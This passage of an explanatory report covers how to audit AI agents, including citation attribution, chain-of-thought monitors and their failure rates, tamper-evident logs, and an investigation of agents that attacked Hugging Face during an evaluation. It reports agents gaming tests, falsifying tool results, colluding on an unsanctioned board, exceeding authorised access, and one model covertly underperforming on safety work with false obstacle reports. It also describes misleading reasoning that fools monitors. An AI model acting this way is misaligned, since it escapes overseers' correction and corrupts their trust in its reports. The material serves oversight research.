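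The rate depends on how plausible the false date is. For the 14-billion-parameter model, it was 8.5 per cent when the date was two to five years off and 17.6 per cent when the date was more than a century off. Rejecting an absurd date is good judgement, so the lower figure is probably closer to ordinary use. In about a quarter of its records, this model repeated the false date but added that the source looked wrong, and Abbas and colleagues counted these answers as based on the passages.

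Small mistakes in such a test can distort the result. In an earlier version, the researchers edited the text of the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the original year in a title. Correcting this reduced the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7 to 8.2 per cent. A developer who tries the test on the refund agent should change the limit in every document and heading that mentions it.

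Abbas and colleagues also tried an automatic support check, in which a second model judges whether a passage implies a claim. It separated claims based on memory from claims based on the passages no better than chance. They attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with what they have written. That would be a good explanation if the passages were unedited, but the researchers had removed the original value from every passage. None of the 35 claims that Qwen2.5-7B made from memory cited a passage containing the value it gave. The checker should have detected the contradiction, so the result mainly shows that it was bad at comparing numbers. With ordinary documents, even a perfect checker could show only that a passage supports a claim, not that the model based the claim on it.

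### Removing passages one at a time

Another way to measure a passage's influence is to remove it and see how much less likely the recorded answer becomes. *AttriBoT* (2024) calls this leave-one-out attribution. For passage i,

influence(i) = log p(answer | all passages) − log p(answer | all passages except i)

Suppose the agent's answer about the 120-euro limit has a probability of 0.80 with all passages in the context. Removing the passage it cites lowers the probability to 0.78, while removing an uncited passage lowers it to 0.20. The cited passage has an influence of log(0.80/0.78) ≈ 0.03 and the uncited one log(0.80/0.20) ≈ 1.39. The citation may be correct, but the answer depended far more on the uncited passage.

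The model has to process the full context once, then again for each passage removed. This takes a lot of compute when the context is long, and it requires access to the model's output probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. Users of those models would have to generate many answers with and without the passage and compare how often the original answer appears.

The method can fail when two passages state the same fact. Suppose the travel policy and a page of frequently asked questions both give the limit. If the developer removes either one, the model can still get the figure from the other, and the probability falls only from 0.80 to 0.79. Each passage has an influence of about 0.01. If the developer removes both, the probability falls to 0.20, so together they have an influence of 1.39. An auditor who looked only at the individual scores would wrongly conclude that neither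 passage mattered.

One remedy is to remove passages with the same content as a group. Another is the Shapley value, which *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) applies to documents. It averages what a document adds over all possible combinations of the others. In the example, each passage gets

½ · [log(0.79/0.20) + log(0.80/0.79)] = ½ · log(0.80/0.20) ≈ 0.69

The two passages now share the credit equally. But the number of combinations doubles with each additional passage, from 32 for five passages to more than a million for twenty, so developers have to approximate.

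Tests of attribution methods may understate this problem. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examines a masking procedure that discards ambiguous cases. Of 145 questions about single pages, the procedure kept 68 per cent of those whose answer appeared only once but only 37 per cent of those whose answer had a copy.

Citations don't resolve the ambiguity. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) replayed recorded searches by a GPT-5.4 agent in which two documents supported the same fact. When they rewrote one document with headings and lists instead of continuous prose, the agent cited it about 0.5 more times per answer, but was not clearly more or less likely to cite it at all. When they regenerated the answers from identical transcripts, 15 per cent of the decisions to cite or not cite a document changed. An auditor who reruns the refund agent once and gets a different citation therefore can't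 assume that the documents caused the difference.

A model's memory can also act as a second copy of the fact, one that a developer can't remove. In the tests by Abbas and colleagues, leave-one-out scores were only a weak guide to whether a claim came from memory. ContextCite, a method that estimates influence from many random removals, did no better than chance on the one model they tried. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a way to adapt leave-one-out to this problem. The adapted method divides each positive score by the sum of all positive scores and treats passages with at least an average share as sources. If three passages score 0.03, 0.01 and 0, the first has a 75 per cent share and counts as a source, although removing it barely affects the answer. The rule can attribute an answer wholly to memory only if no removal makes the answer less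 likely.

Comparing the model's prediction of the disputed number with and without the passages worked better. But it measures what the model knew, which may differ from what it used. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without passages for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the edited passages in 191 of them. Abbas and colleagues found that at best 45 per cent of the claims their detector flagged came from memory, and they consider the detector too inaccurate to act on. For an important decision, an auditor would do better to change the relevant fact and rerun the agent.

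### When early results shape later searches

All these tests start with a fixed set of passages, but an agent that searches repeatedly influences which passages it sees. If the refund agent reads the hotel approval and decides that the trip is covered, it may search for "ticket covered by approved trip" and never retrieve the clause on ticket prices. The log of this second search would show a reasonable query and relevant results, even though the agent had made a mistake in the step before it.

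A log can help connect these steps even if it doesn't record the agent's reasoning. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) analyses 14.44 million search requests and checks whether new words in a query had appeared in earlier results. A match suggests that the agent took the word from those results, although the model could have supplied it from memory.

Repeated searches often return documents the agent has already retrieved. In the 26,482 recorded runs that *ITER* (2026) examines, on average only 3.9 of every ten results were new from the eighth search onwards. In an example from *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026), an agent searched twelve times and received 60 results, which included only 28 different documents and nothing on the two most important aspects of the question. A developer can count the new documents in the log to notice when an agent has stopped making progress.

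The order of the results can also affect the conclusion. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two models search for studies on 200 questions from medical reviews, and scored each study from −1 to 1 by which side of the question it supported. Moving the supporting studies to the top of the results, rather than the opposing ones, changed the average score of the studies the models read by 0.24, although the same studies were available. An agent could cite every study it read correctly and still give a one-sided answer.

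Xiao and colleagues correct for this by predicting the score of every available study and adjusting the average using the studies the agent opened. A study counts for more if the agent was unlikely to open it. This reduced the effect of the order from 0.24 to 0.15, but the average error fell only from 0.174 to 0.158. The method also requires a complete list of the available documents and the agent's probability of choosing each one, which ordinary logs rarely include. A developer still has to run the search with different orders to measure how the order affected what an agent read.

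*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) finds that answers depend more on the order of the first evidence when agents search for themselves than when they receive all the documents at once. It also finds that agents that start with a failed line of search in their context tend to continue it. The length of the context did not explain this, since the comparison agents started with neutral text of similar length.

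### Citations in research reports

Deep research agents search many sources and write long reports with citations that usually lead to real documents. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,863 citations by biomedical agents and found that only about 0.7 per cent had invented identifiers, but 15.9 per cent of the real ones pointed to a paper that did not support the claim. A company that only tests whether links work would miss these errors.

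Other measurements vary with the task and the scoring. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which 78 to 94 per cent of citations supported their claims, depending on the system. On a newer benchmark drawn from real use of the search service Perplexity, the best system scored 65 per cent for citation quality. Neither benchmark measures whether the cited source led the system to make the claim.

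In a system with several agents, a wrong citation can also enter at different points, because one agent may take notes from the sources and another may write the report from those notes without reading the sources. For *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), annotators compare each sentence of a report with the plan, the research notes and the list of sources the agents verified. If the notes contain the right source but the report cites a different one, the developer should correct the agent that writes the report. If the notes already contain the wrong source, the error occurred earlier. A developer can tell these cases apart only if the log includes the notes as well as the search results and the final report.

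## Does reading the reasoning help a reviewer detect violations?

A company that processes thousands of refunds can't pay people to read every log to find the wrong ones. It can instead have a language model monitor the logs and pass suspicious runs to a person. According to METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use such monitors. Taylor and colleagues describe monitors that read an agent's actions, its reasoning or both. If the reasoning shows what the agent was trying to do, a monitor that reads it should catch more violations. OpenAI found this in 2025, but a British test in 2026 showed the reverse.

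### Missed violations and false alarms

A monitor produces a false negative when it fails to flag a violation, and a false positive when it flags a harmless run. The number of false positives depends heavily on the base rate, the share of runs that contain a violation.

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 refund claims and breaks the rules in 100 of them. The monitor catches 81 of these violations. Assume that it also flags 2 per cent of the 9,900 harmless runs, which gives 198 false alarms. The share of its alerts that are correct is

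81 / (81 + 198) ≈ 29%

About seven in ten alerts are therefore false, although the monitor classifies 98 per cent of harmless runs correctly. The table shows the effect of changing one number.

| Case | Violations caught | False alarms | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 81 | 198 | 29% |
| The monitor catches every violation | 100 | 198 | 34% |
| The false-positive rate falls to 0.2% | 81 | 20 | 80% |
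| 1,000 of the 10,000 runs are violations | 810 | 180 | 82% |

When violations are rare, reducing false alarms saves reviewers much more work than raising the detection rate. Reading the agent's reasoning could help with either. It might reveal a violation that looks harmless in the action log, or explain an odd but legitimate payment that would otherwise set off an alarm. Researchers have to measure both missed violations and false alarms to find out whether it helps.

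### How OpenAI compared the monitors

*Monitoring Monitorability*, which OpenAI's researchers presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compares three monitors. The action-only monitor receives tool calls, their results and the final answer. The reasoning-only monitor receives only the chain of thought, and the third receives everything. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), the test suite has 13 evaluations in 24 environments, which fall into three groups.

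| Type of test | What the researchers do | What the monitor has to detect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Run the agent with and without an added piece of information | Whether the information influenced the agent | A patient's own diagnosis, added to a list of symptoms |
| Process | Choose problems that experts know only a few ways to solve | Whether the agent used one of these ways | Finding a muon's speed from its lifetime and the distance it travels |
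| Outcome-property | Set tasks in which the result reveals how the agent behaved | Whether the agent behaved that way | An impossible coding task, in which passing the tests proves that the agent cheated |

The researchers score a monitor by multiplying its true positive rate (the share of violations it flags) by its true negative rate (the share of harmless runs it leaves alone). They call this score g-mean²:

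g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The refund monitor would score 0.81 × 0.98 ≈ 0.79. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that flags every run scores 0. Unlike the share of correct alerts, the score doesn't depend on how common violations are, so researchers can use it to compare agents that misbehave at different rates. But a company can't use it to predict how many false alarms to expect, because the refund monitor scores 0.79 whether 29 or 82 per cent of its alerts are correct.

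Intervention tests need a different definition of the true positive rate, because nobody can tell which answers the added information caused. Suppose an agent picks one option of a multiple-choice question 25 per cent of the time without a hint and 85 per cent of the time with a hint that points to it. The hint must have caused at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or 71 per cent of the answers that match it. A monitor that flags at least 71 per cent of the matching answers scores 100 per cent for detection, and one that flags fewer scores proportionally lower.

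This standard can be lenient. In the researchers' example, the agent follows the hint 80 per cent of the time and guesses otherwise, so the hint caused 80 of the 85 points. A monitor could then miss a quarter of the influenced answers and still receive a perfect detection score.

The second factor combines the true negative rates from runs with and without the information, so a monitor can't do well by handling only the easier runs correctly. In process tests, an agent with a wrong answer may have used the right theorem and then miscalculated. The researchers therefore couldn't identify reliable negatives and set the true negative rate to 1, which removes the second factor.

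### What OpenAI found

GPT-5 Thinking, used as the monitor, got middling results when it read only the agent's actions. It did significantly better at every level of reasoning effort when it read only the reasoning, and it generally did best when it saw everything. OpenAI reports that monitoring the reasoning had a substantial advantage over monitoring actions and final answers in almost every setting.

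Part of this advantage arises because intervention tests require the monitor to judge why an agent acted, which the action log often doesn't show. A payment looks the same in the log whether or not a director's comment influenced it. The outcome-property tests are the more useful comparison for finding wrongful payments, because the violation lies in what the agent did. On average across these tests, both monitors that read the reasoning caught a high share of violations.

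Monitors missed some violations in Flaky-tools, a group of tasks in which the agent's tools failed or essential information was missing. The violation was to claim success or hide the failure. Some of these lies left no sign in the reasoning, and the researchers point out that an agent can lie about finishing a task without reasoning about it. Outside this group, the only misses the researchers found in the outcome-property tests seemed to be labelling errors. Monitors also did very poorly on Scruples, which tests whether an agent's judgement of a personal dispute shifts to agree with the user.

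The evidence on false alarms is weaker. Many outcome-property scores were low because the monitors flagged runs labelled harmless. In some of these runs, the agent had tried and failed to commit sabotage, so the alarm was reasonable and the label misleading. The researchers removed some of the ambiguous runs. They did not adjust the monitors to a fixed false-positive rate on ordinary work, although they describe doing so as common practice in the field. They expect the rate to be lower in normal use and say, anecdotally, that false alarms have not been a major problem when monitoring OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. A company whose agent breaks the rules in 1 per cent of runs would need to measure the false-positive rate on its own claims.

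The study also left out Claude 4 and recent Gemini models because their providers return only summaries of the reasoning. It therefore doesn't show how much a monitor gains from the summaries that most customers of commercial models can log.

A company that can log both the reasoning and the visible answer should give the monitor the reasoning. In the hint tests of *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, only 0.5 per cent of influenced cases had an answer that mentioned the hint and reasoning that did not. The paper recommends flagging any divergence between the two, which would also catch the more common case in which the reasoning mentions an influence and the answer leaves it out.

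### Longer reasoning, smaller models and harder-working monitors

Longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, but larger models may write out less of their reasoning. To separate these effects, OpenAI researchers pretrained a family of models with amounts of compute that ranged over a factor of 100. They then trained all the models on the same reinforcement learning tasks and compared them at equal levels of ability.

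Switching to a smaller model that reasons at length slightly reduced ability. OpenAI calls this loss, together with the extra computation, a monitorability tax. The size of the tax is uncertain because the researchers trained each model only once and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend well. They also measured ability only in mathematics, science and coding, so a company would have to check whether a smaller model makes more mistakes with refunds before switching to it.

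When the researchers used o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI model, as the monitor, its results improved as it reasoned for longer about the agent's runs, and improved faster if it could read the agent's reasoning. This suggests that a company can get more out of a recorded chain of thought by letting the monitor reason about it for longer.

Another method is to question the agent after the run. The researchers kept the original reasoning in the context and asked, for example, "Did you do something sketchy?" Detection improved, most of all for agents that had reasoned only briefly. The gain was smaller when the monitor saw only the agent's reply, without the reasoning behind it. AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often hadn't reasoned about it in their chain of thought either. A company should therefore treat an admission as a useful lead, but should not take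 a denial as evidence that the agent followed the rules.

### When reasoning made the monitor worse

In AISI's simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19 per cent of the violations when it read only the action log, and 51 per cent when it also read the full reasoning. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) reports these figures from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra.

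If the refund monitor changed in the same way, it would catch 49 of the 100 wrongful payments instead of 81, leaving 32 more in the unflagged runs. If its false-positive rate stayed at the assumed 2 per cent, 20 per cent of its alerts would be correct, down from 29 per cent. The company would also pay more to run the monitor, because it would process more text.

According to Exame, the system card doesn't say how many records the comparison included or why the monitor did worse. If both rates refer to the same records and are rounded to whole numbers, there were at least 37 records. With 37, the monitor would have missed 7 violations when it saw only the actions and 19 when it also saw the reasoning. Even with so few records, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference if the records were independent. But if they were repeated runs of only one or two scenarios, the result might not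 apply to other tasks.

Exame gives no false-positive rate for either condition, which is a more serious gap. Reading the reasoning may have made the monitor flag less overall, so that it missed more violations but also raised fewer false alarms. In that case, a lower alert threshold might have caught some of the missed violations. To rule this out, AISI would need to compare the two conditions at the same false-positive rate.

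Fewer false alarms still probably did not make up for the missed violations. When the monitor read the reasoning, its g-mean² was at most 0.49, even if it raised no false alarms. When it read only the actions, its g-mean² was 0.81 times the true negative rate. The actions-only score would have been lower only if the monitor had wrongly flagged about 40 per cent or more of the harmless runs, which would make it of little practical use.

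### How a plausible justification misleads a reviewer

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning as well as its actions can do worse if it gives the reasoning too much weight, even though in theory it could ignore the reasoning and judge the actions alone. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, Science News, September 2026) describes research suggesting that monitoring can fail when an agent's reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

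In the faulty refund, for example, the action log contains "hotel: approved" followed by a payment for a train ticket. A monitor that reads only these entries has to compare them. A monitor that also reads the reasoning finds "The manager approved the trip, so the ticket is covered," which makes the entries seem consistent. If it accepts this explanation, it may stop checking whether the approval names the right item.

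The weight that the sentence deserves depends on how often agents write it when they break the rules:

odds of a violation after reading = odds from the actions × p(text | violation) / p(text | no violation)

Suppose the actions alone suggest that a violation is as likely as not, so the odds of a violation are 1. Agents write a sentence like this in 60 per cent of proper refunds, and the monitor uses an estimate of 10 per cent for wrongful ones. It therefore calculates odds of 0.10/0.60, or a probability of 14 per cent. But if agents in fact write the sentence in 50 per cent of wrongful refunds, the correct probability is 45 per cent. A monitor that raises an alert above 30 per cent would let the payment through because it gave the innocent explanation too much weight.

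Agents may write such explanations especially often when they break a rule. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes how AISI studied why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorised attack during a test. The researchers repeatedly edited a summary of the run to make clear that the target was a real person outside the test. Mythos 5 attacked just as often, and justified this by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated. It never mistook a simulated target for a real one. AISI calls this motivated reasoning. A reviewer who assumes that an agent's mistakes are unbiased will put too much trust in explanations that justify the action.

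Mythos 5 sometimes also wrote that an attack would be harmful and then carried it out. A monitor that sees both the text and the action can notice the contradiction, but one that reads only the text would see a sound judgement. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores reasoning by whether a person can follow it and whether it includes all the steps needed for the output. It uses separate tests for cases in which a model plans a safe response but produces a harmful one, so a high score doesn't rule out such cases.

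A model's reasoning can mislead people as well. In the study that Kambhampati and colleagues reported, readers who saw the reasoning accepted more wrong answers than those who saw only the answers. An employee who reads the refund agent's full log might therefore make the same mistake as the monitor.

### What could reconcile the results

The simplest explanation is that the tasks differ. Reasoning can help a great deal when the actions reveal little, as in many of OpenAI's intervention tests. In AISI's simulation, the actions alone were enough to catch 81 per cent of the violations, so the reasoning could help in fewer cases and mislead in more. This explanation is incomplete, because OpenAI's monitors also did well with reasoning on tasks where the violation was in the actions.

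Detection probably also depends on how the violation arises. In two of OpenAI's outcome-property tests, the prompt tells the agent to carry out a malicious side task. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) finds that such instructions tend to surface in the reasoning, where a monitor can see them. The paper compares two versions of each task, one that mentions a biasing detail in passing and one that orders the agent to act on the detail and hide that it did. The passing mention still changed the agent's behaviour, but the monitor's detection rate was lower than with the explicit order, by 41 to 46 percentage points in two of four settings and by 11 points in a third.

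OpenAI's suite includes both kinds of influence, but on different tasks, so the effect of the instruction can't be separated from the effect of the task. The matched versions separate the two effects. A director's comment on a refund claim is more like the passing mention than the instruction, so OpenAI's sabotage tests may overstate how often a monitor would detect the comment's influence.

Some misbehaviour is hard to recognise in any single run. OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra, when working on safety research, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. Zvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes their finding that most of these sessions contained no obvious decision to underperform and that the monitors had not flagged them as misaligned. The researchers found the pattern by comparing matched tasks. Astra completed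 about 10 per cent of the hidden requirements when they presented a task as safety research, and about 16 per cent when they presented it as capabilities work. One researcher says they have no evidence that this was strategic. A company could look for similar patterns by giving its agent matched claims that differ in one detail, such as the department.

The monitor's ability is a less convincing explanation. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) stresses that even readable, faithful reasoning is useful only if a monitor can use it to detect dangerous behaviour. But GPT-6.2 Astra is far more capable than the GPT-5 Thinking model OpenAI used, and OpenAI found that more capable models generally make better monitors.

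The agent under review may matter more. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than that of earlier models. This could explain why reading the reasoning didn't help the monitor. For the reasoning to have made detection worse, it would also have had to make violations look acceptable.

AISI raises the possibility of correlated failures, since models from the same family may share blind spots. GPT-6.2 Astra might find GPT-6 Astra's justifications convincing because it would reason similarly. However, both conditions used the same two models, so their relationship can explain the increase only if it affects how the monitor reads reasoning more than how it reads actions. OpenAI's experiments are also evidence against a general effect, because GPT-5 Thinking benefited from reading the reasoning of other runs of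 the same model.

Running another company's monitor on the same records could test the explanation directly. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. According to Exame, AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

The order of the evidence could also have contributed. In a ReAct log, each thought comes before its action, so the monitor reads the agent's justification before it sees what the agent did. If it read the actions first, it might notice the mismatch between hotel and ticket before reading the agent's explanation. Xiao and colleagues found that the order of search results affected which studies an agent read, but this is only weak evidence of how a monitor weighs a justification. Researchers could measure the effect of order by giving several monitors from different companies the same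 records, once with the reasoning first and once with the actions first, and comparing the results at the same false-positive rate.

All these tests may also differ from normal use. In an OpenAI study that Exame describes, six models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts at one test, depending on the model. In the sample of real Codex sessions, the range was 4.6 to 23.5 per cent. An agent that suspects it is being tested may act or reason differently, so detection rates from simulations may not hold for real refunds.

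Until researchers know which explanation is right, the company can use two monitors to keep the reasoning from overriding an alarm. One would judge only the actions, the other would read the full record, and the software would alert a person if either flagged the run. In the refund example, this would catch at least the 81 violations visible in the actions. But if each monitor wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless runs, there could be up to 396 false alarms. Even if the second monitor found another nine violations, only about 19 per cent of the alerts might be correct. The company would have to weigh the cost of those nine wrongful refunds against the time employees would spend checking up to 198 more false alarms.

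## What an audit can establish from an agent's records

When a monitor flags a refund, someone still has to establish what the agent did and whether it was allowed to. An auditor may have to do this months later, for readers who won't rely on the agent's own account. Suppose the agent paid 140 euros for the train ticket after writing, "I checked the approvals database, and the manager approved this ticket." The event log contains a search for the travel policy and a call to the payment tool, but no approval lookup.

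*Your Chain-of-Thought Is a Story, Not an Audit Log*, a blog post by Pan, argues that audit findings must rest on recorded events. On this view, an auditor can use the agent's reasoning as testimony but has to check it against another record. A model can write that it will check a permission and, in the next sentence, that the check passed, whether it called the permission tool, called a different tool, guessed without calling any, or ignored the result. Pan therefore wants the software that executes tool calls to write the audit log, including the arguments it sent, the permissions that applied and the results it received.

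Pan's attempt to measure how unreliable reasoning is is less convincing. He treats the 25 per cent mention rate in Anthropic's hint test as an upper limit on how much weight reasoning deserves as evidence. But that test measured how often models leave out something that influenced their answer, not how often a model that claims to have called a tool did so. A company can measure that directly by comparing such claims with its event logs. If 970 of 1,000 claimed approval lookups have a matching call, the agent's statements about lookups are usually true, and the company has also found the 30 refunds it needs to examine.

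For an auditor, as for a monitor, the weight a statement deserves depends on how often agents also write it when they break the rules. An agent's admission that an approval is missing is therefore a stronger lead than a routine claim to have checked.

The lookup may be missing from the agent's log because the logging software failed while the agent carried on, or because the agent read the approval in an email instead of the database. The auditor can look for a query in the database's own access log and for an approval in the model's inputs. If there is neither, the agent's statement is false. The auditor still won't know why the model wrote it, but can report that the company paid without the required check.

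### Which record answers which question

The main questions in an audit call for different records.

| Audit question | Record that answers it | Finding for the refund | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Tool calls and results, confirmed by the system that received them | The bank transferred 140 euros | Did the agent also act outside the logged tools? |
| With what permission? | Entries from the approvals database and the system that enforces access rules | No approval above 120 euros exists for this ticket | Did the manager agree orally? |
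| On what information? | The input to each model call, with document versions | The current clause on ticket prices was in the context | Did the model use the clause? |
| For what stated reason? | The reasoning text, labelled as raw or summarised | The agent wrote that the manager had approved the ticket | Did this reason lead to the payment? |

Even if an agent writes no reasoning, an auditor can establish what it did, whether it was allowed to, and what information it had. Those facts are often enough for a finding, since a payment made without the required approval breaks the company's policy whatever the agent's reason was. The stated reason is more useful for deciding what to do next. If the agent wrote that the database was unavailable, for example, the developer should check the connection.

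### Graphs that connect claims to evidence

A long run can contain thousands of log entries, and a reviewer has to find the few that bear on a particular claim. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that builds a graph to help with this. The system runs beside a coding agent and copies the session's messages, tool calls and results unchanged. A language model then groups these records into units of work, such as a command with its output, and groups the units into phases, such as inspection or validation. Files, tables and plots have their own nodes. Labelled links show, for example, that a command produced a file, that a test checked it or that a result supports a claim.

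To check the refund, a reviewer would start from the claim that the manager approved the ticket and follow its "supports" link back to the evidence. That evidence should be a database result, but LEDGER also turns the agent's messages and reasoning notes into evidence nodes, so it might be another statement by the agent. The reviewer has to open the record to see which it is.

Kim and colleagues demonstrated LEDGER on two GPT-5.5 sessions in OpenAI's Codex. In one, the agent cleaned hourly air-quality data and reported the typical daily pattern. The graph linked the report to its tables and plot, and linked those to the script that made them, including a failed first attempt and its repair. In the other, the agent added a path-finding function to NetworkX, a Python library. The first test run checked the function's main behaviour, and the agent later added handling for missing nodes with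 a separate test. In its final status, the agent reported one passing run, while the graph showed which test covered which behaviour.

These demonstrations don't measure whether reviewers find more errors with the graph, or how often its links are right. Kim and colleagues call the graph an audit aid, not a source of truth, because the language model can group or link records wrongly. They let reviewers open the original records with one click, and leave for future work a test of whether the graph is stable across repeated runs on the same session.

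*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes Agent-BOM, a single graph for security audits named after the bill of materials that lists a product's components. One of its two layers contains the lasting parts of the system, such as models, tools and stored memory. The other contains what happens in a run, from inputs and goals to reasoning, decisions and actions. An auditor uses the graph to find out where a risk entered, how it developed, whether it persisted or spread to other agents, what triggered the dangerous action and what harm resulted.

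Suppose the refund agent had also saved a note in its memory that approval of a trip covers the ticket. An audit with Agent-BOM would take four steps.

1. Locate the entry point, here the hotel approval that the agent took to cover the ticket.
2. Trace backwards to find where this information came from and who supplied it.
3. Trace forwards to the payment, the note in memory and any later claims in which the agent used the note.
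4. Check the permissions and other attributes along the path, such as whether anyone had authorised the payment.

The forward trace could reveal wrongful refunds that the company would miss if it examined only the original run.

Li and colleagues tested the Agent-BOM graph on four staged attacks in OpenClaw, an environment for running agents. Together, the attacks covered ten risks from a list by OWASP, an organisation for software security, and included poisoned memory and hijacked tools. The researchers report that Agent-BOM reconstructed the attacks. This shows that the graph can represent such cases, but four attacks are too few to estimate how often it would miss one.

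Li and colleagues argue that an audit must include reasoning, because the same file deletion can follow a user's request or a malicious instruction in a retrieved document. Reasoning may help, but an auditor can often tell the two cases apart from the model's inputs alone, since they contain either the request or the document.

### Missing and altered entries

A graph can't correct a log with missing or false entries. A simple protection is to number the entries, which makes a deleted one noticeable. A hash chain also protects their content. The logging software computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

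h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

If someone changes an entry in a hash-chained log, its hash and every later hash change. An auditor who has a copy of the last hash can recompute the chain and detect the change. The company has to store that copy where neither the agent nor the log's administrators can alter it, because anyone who can change both the log and the copy can build a new chain that looks valid.

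A hash chain protects entries only after the software has written them. If an action bypasses the logging software, the chain will be intact but incomplete. If a tool returns a false result, the chain will preserve it. The best protection against both is a second record that the agent can't influence, such as the bank's own list of transfers.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a demanding test of what investigators can learn from an agent's records. OpenAI's agents carried it out during ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behavior for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from an unsanctioned message board. About 1,200 agents had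 used the board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

Recorded events were enough to connect OpenAI's agents with the break-in. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack, and its own investigation had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies' records matched, and this evidence didn't depend on anything the agents had written about their reasons.

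The agents' reasoning was more useful for explaining why they behaved as they did. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the expected answer to any task in the test, yet they then spent days on other ways to cheat. This would be hard to understand from their actions alone, but their reasoning and messages show that they expected a grader to read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. That belief explains their actions even though it was false. OpenAI ran no such check, and they could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

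The agents' reasoning also changed the account of their motive. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, published soon after the attack, reported OpenAI's initial explanation that the agents had wanted to steal solutions to the test. OpenAI's technical report in August still described the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked. They had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model found an interest in the grader in 97 cases, and in solutions or other agents' runs in 89. It judged the grader to be the main motive for about 60 per cent of the agents, and solutions or runs for about 30 per cent.

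The downloads of private data would fit either motive, so an action log could hardly have supplied this information. But Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the classifications in detail and found the two motives hard to separate. Their evidence is good enough to doubt that theft of solutions was the whole explanation, but not to determine the exact share of each motive.

The reasoning also showed that agents knew they were exceeding their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face's systems. Another decided that the activity was malicious and did not take part. That agent would look the same in a log of actions as one that had never noticed the attack. No agent alerted a person, and the investigators found only three to six that had considered doing so.

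An agent's account sometimes conflicted with the board. The agent that started the main board concluded from the replies that many agents had discovered this way of communicating at the same time. According to Wijk and colleagues, it hadn't fully understood that its own messages had inspired the others.

OpenAI could also use statistics to study the causes of the behaviour. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, and some may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 93 per cent of those discussed on the board. This is strong evidence that very hard or impossible tasks contributed to the cheating, and it doesn't depend on the agents' stated motives. OpenAI then reviewed reasoning, actions and outputs from earlier training runs and found that cheating and attempts to probe systems outside the task had become more common as training progressed. This suggests that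 the behaviour began before the test, a question outside the scope of the independent investigation.

### What the investigators could not settle

The agents had also falsified tool results in at least 96 of their own transcripts, or about 7 per cent. In one, a test command that should have returned the word "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found only small experiments that were easy to recognise, but could not rule out that they had missed subtler cases. The agents wrote openly about the tampering in their reasoning and showed no interest in altering the reasoning itself. An auditor who had looked only at tool calls would have had much less warning that some results were false.

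OpenAI's report says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI may mean that no agent changed a log entry after the software wrote it, whereas the results in these transcripts were already false when the software logged them. A hash chain would not have detected them. If the refund agent falsified an approval lookup in the same way, the event log would support its claim, and the auditor would need the database's own records to detect the falsification.

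The investigators also had difficulty establishing how complete the records were. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected mainly for signs of the intrusion, which covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It later provided a much larger set. To test it, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and searched for the action that had written each one. They found the exact action for 93 messages and the likely author of another six. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board. The rest was missing largely because system resets had erased parts of some runs and other transcripts ended early.

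A company can check its refund log in the same way by drawing 100 payments from the bank's records and looking for each in the log. Even if it finds all of them, some other payments may be missing. If a share p of all payments were missing, the chance of finding every one of the 100 would be

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

This chance falls to 5 per cent at p ≈ 0.03. The company could therefore be fairly confident that the log is missing at most about 3 per cent of payments. It would need a larger sample or a full comparison to rule out a smaller gap.

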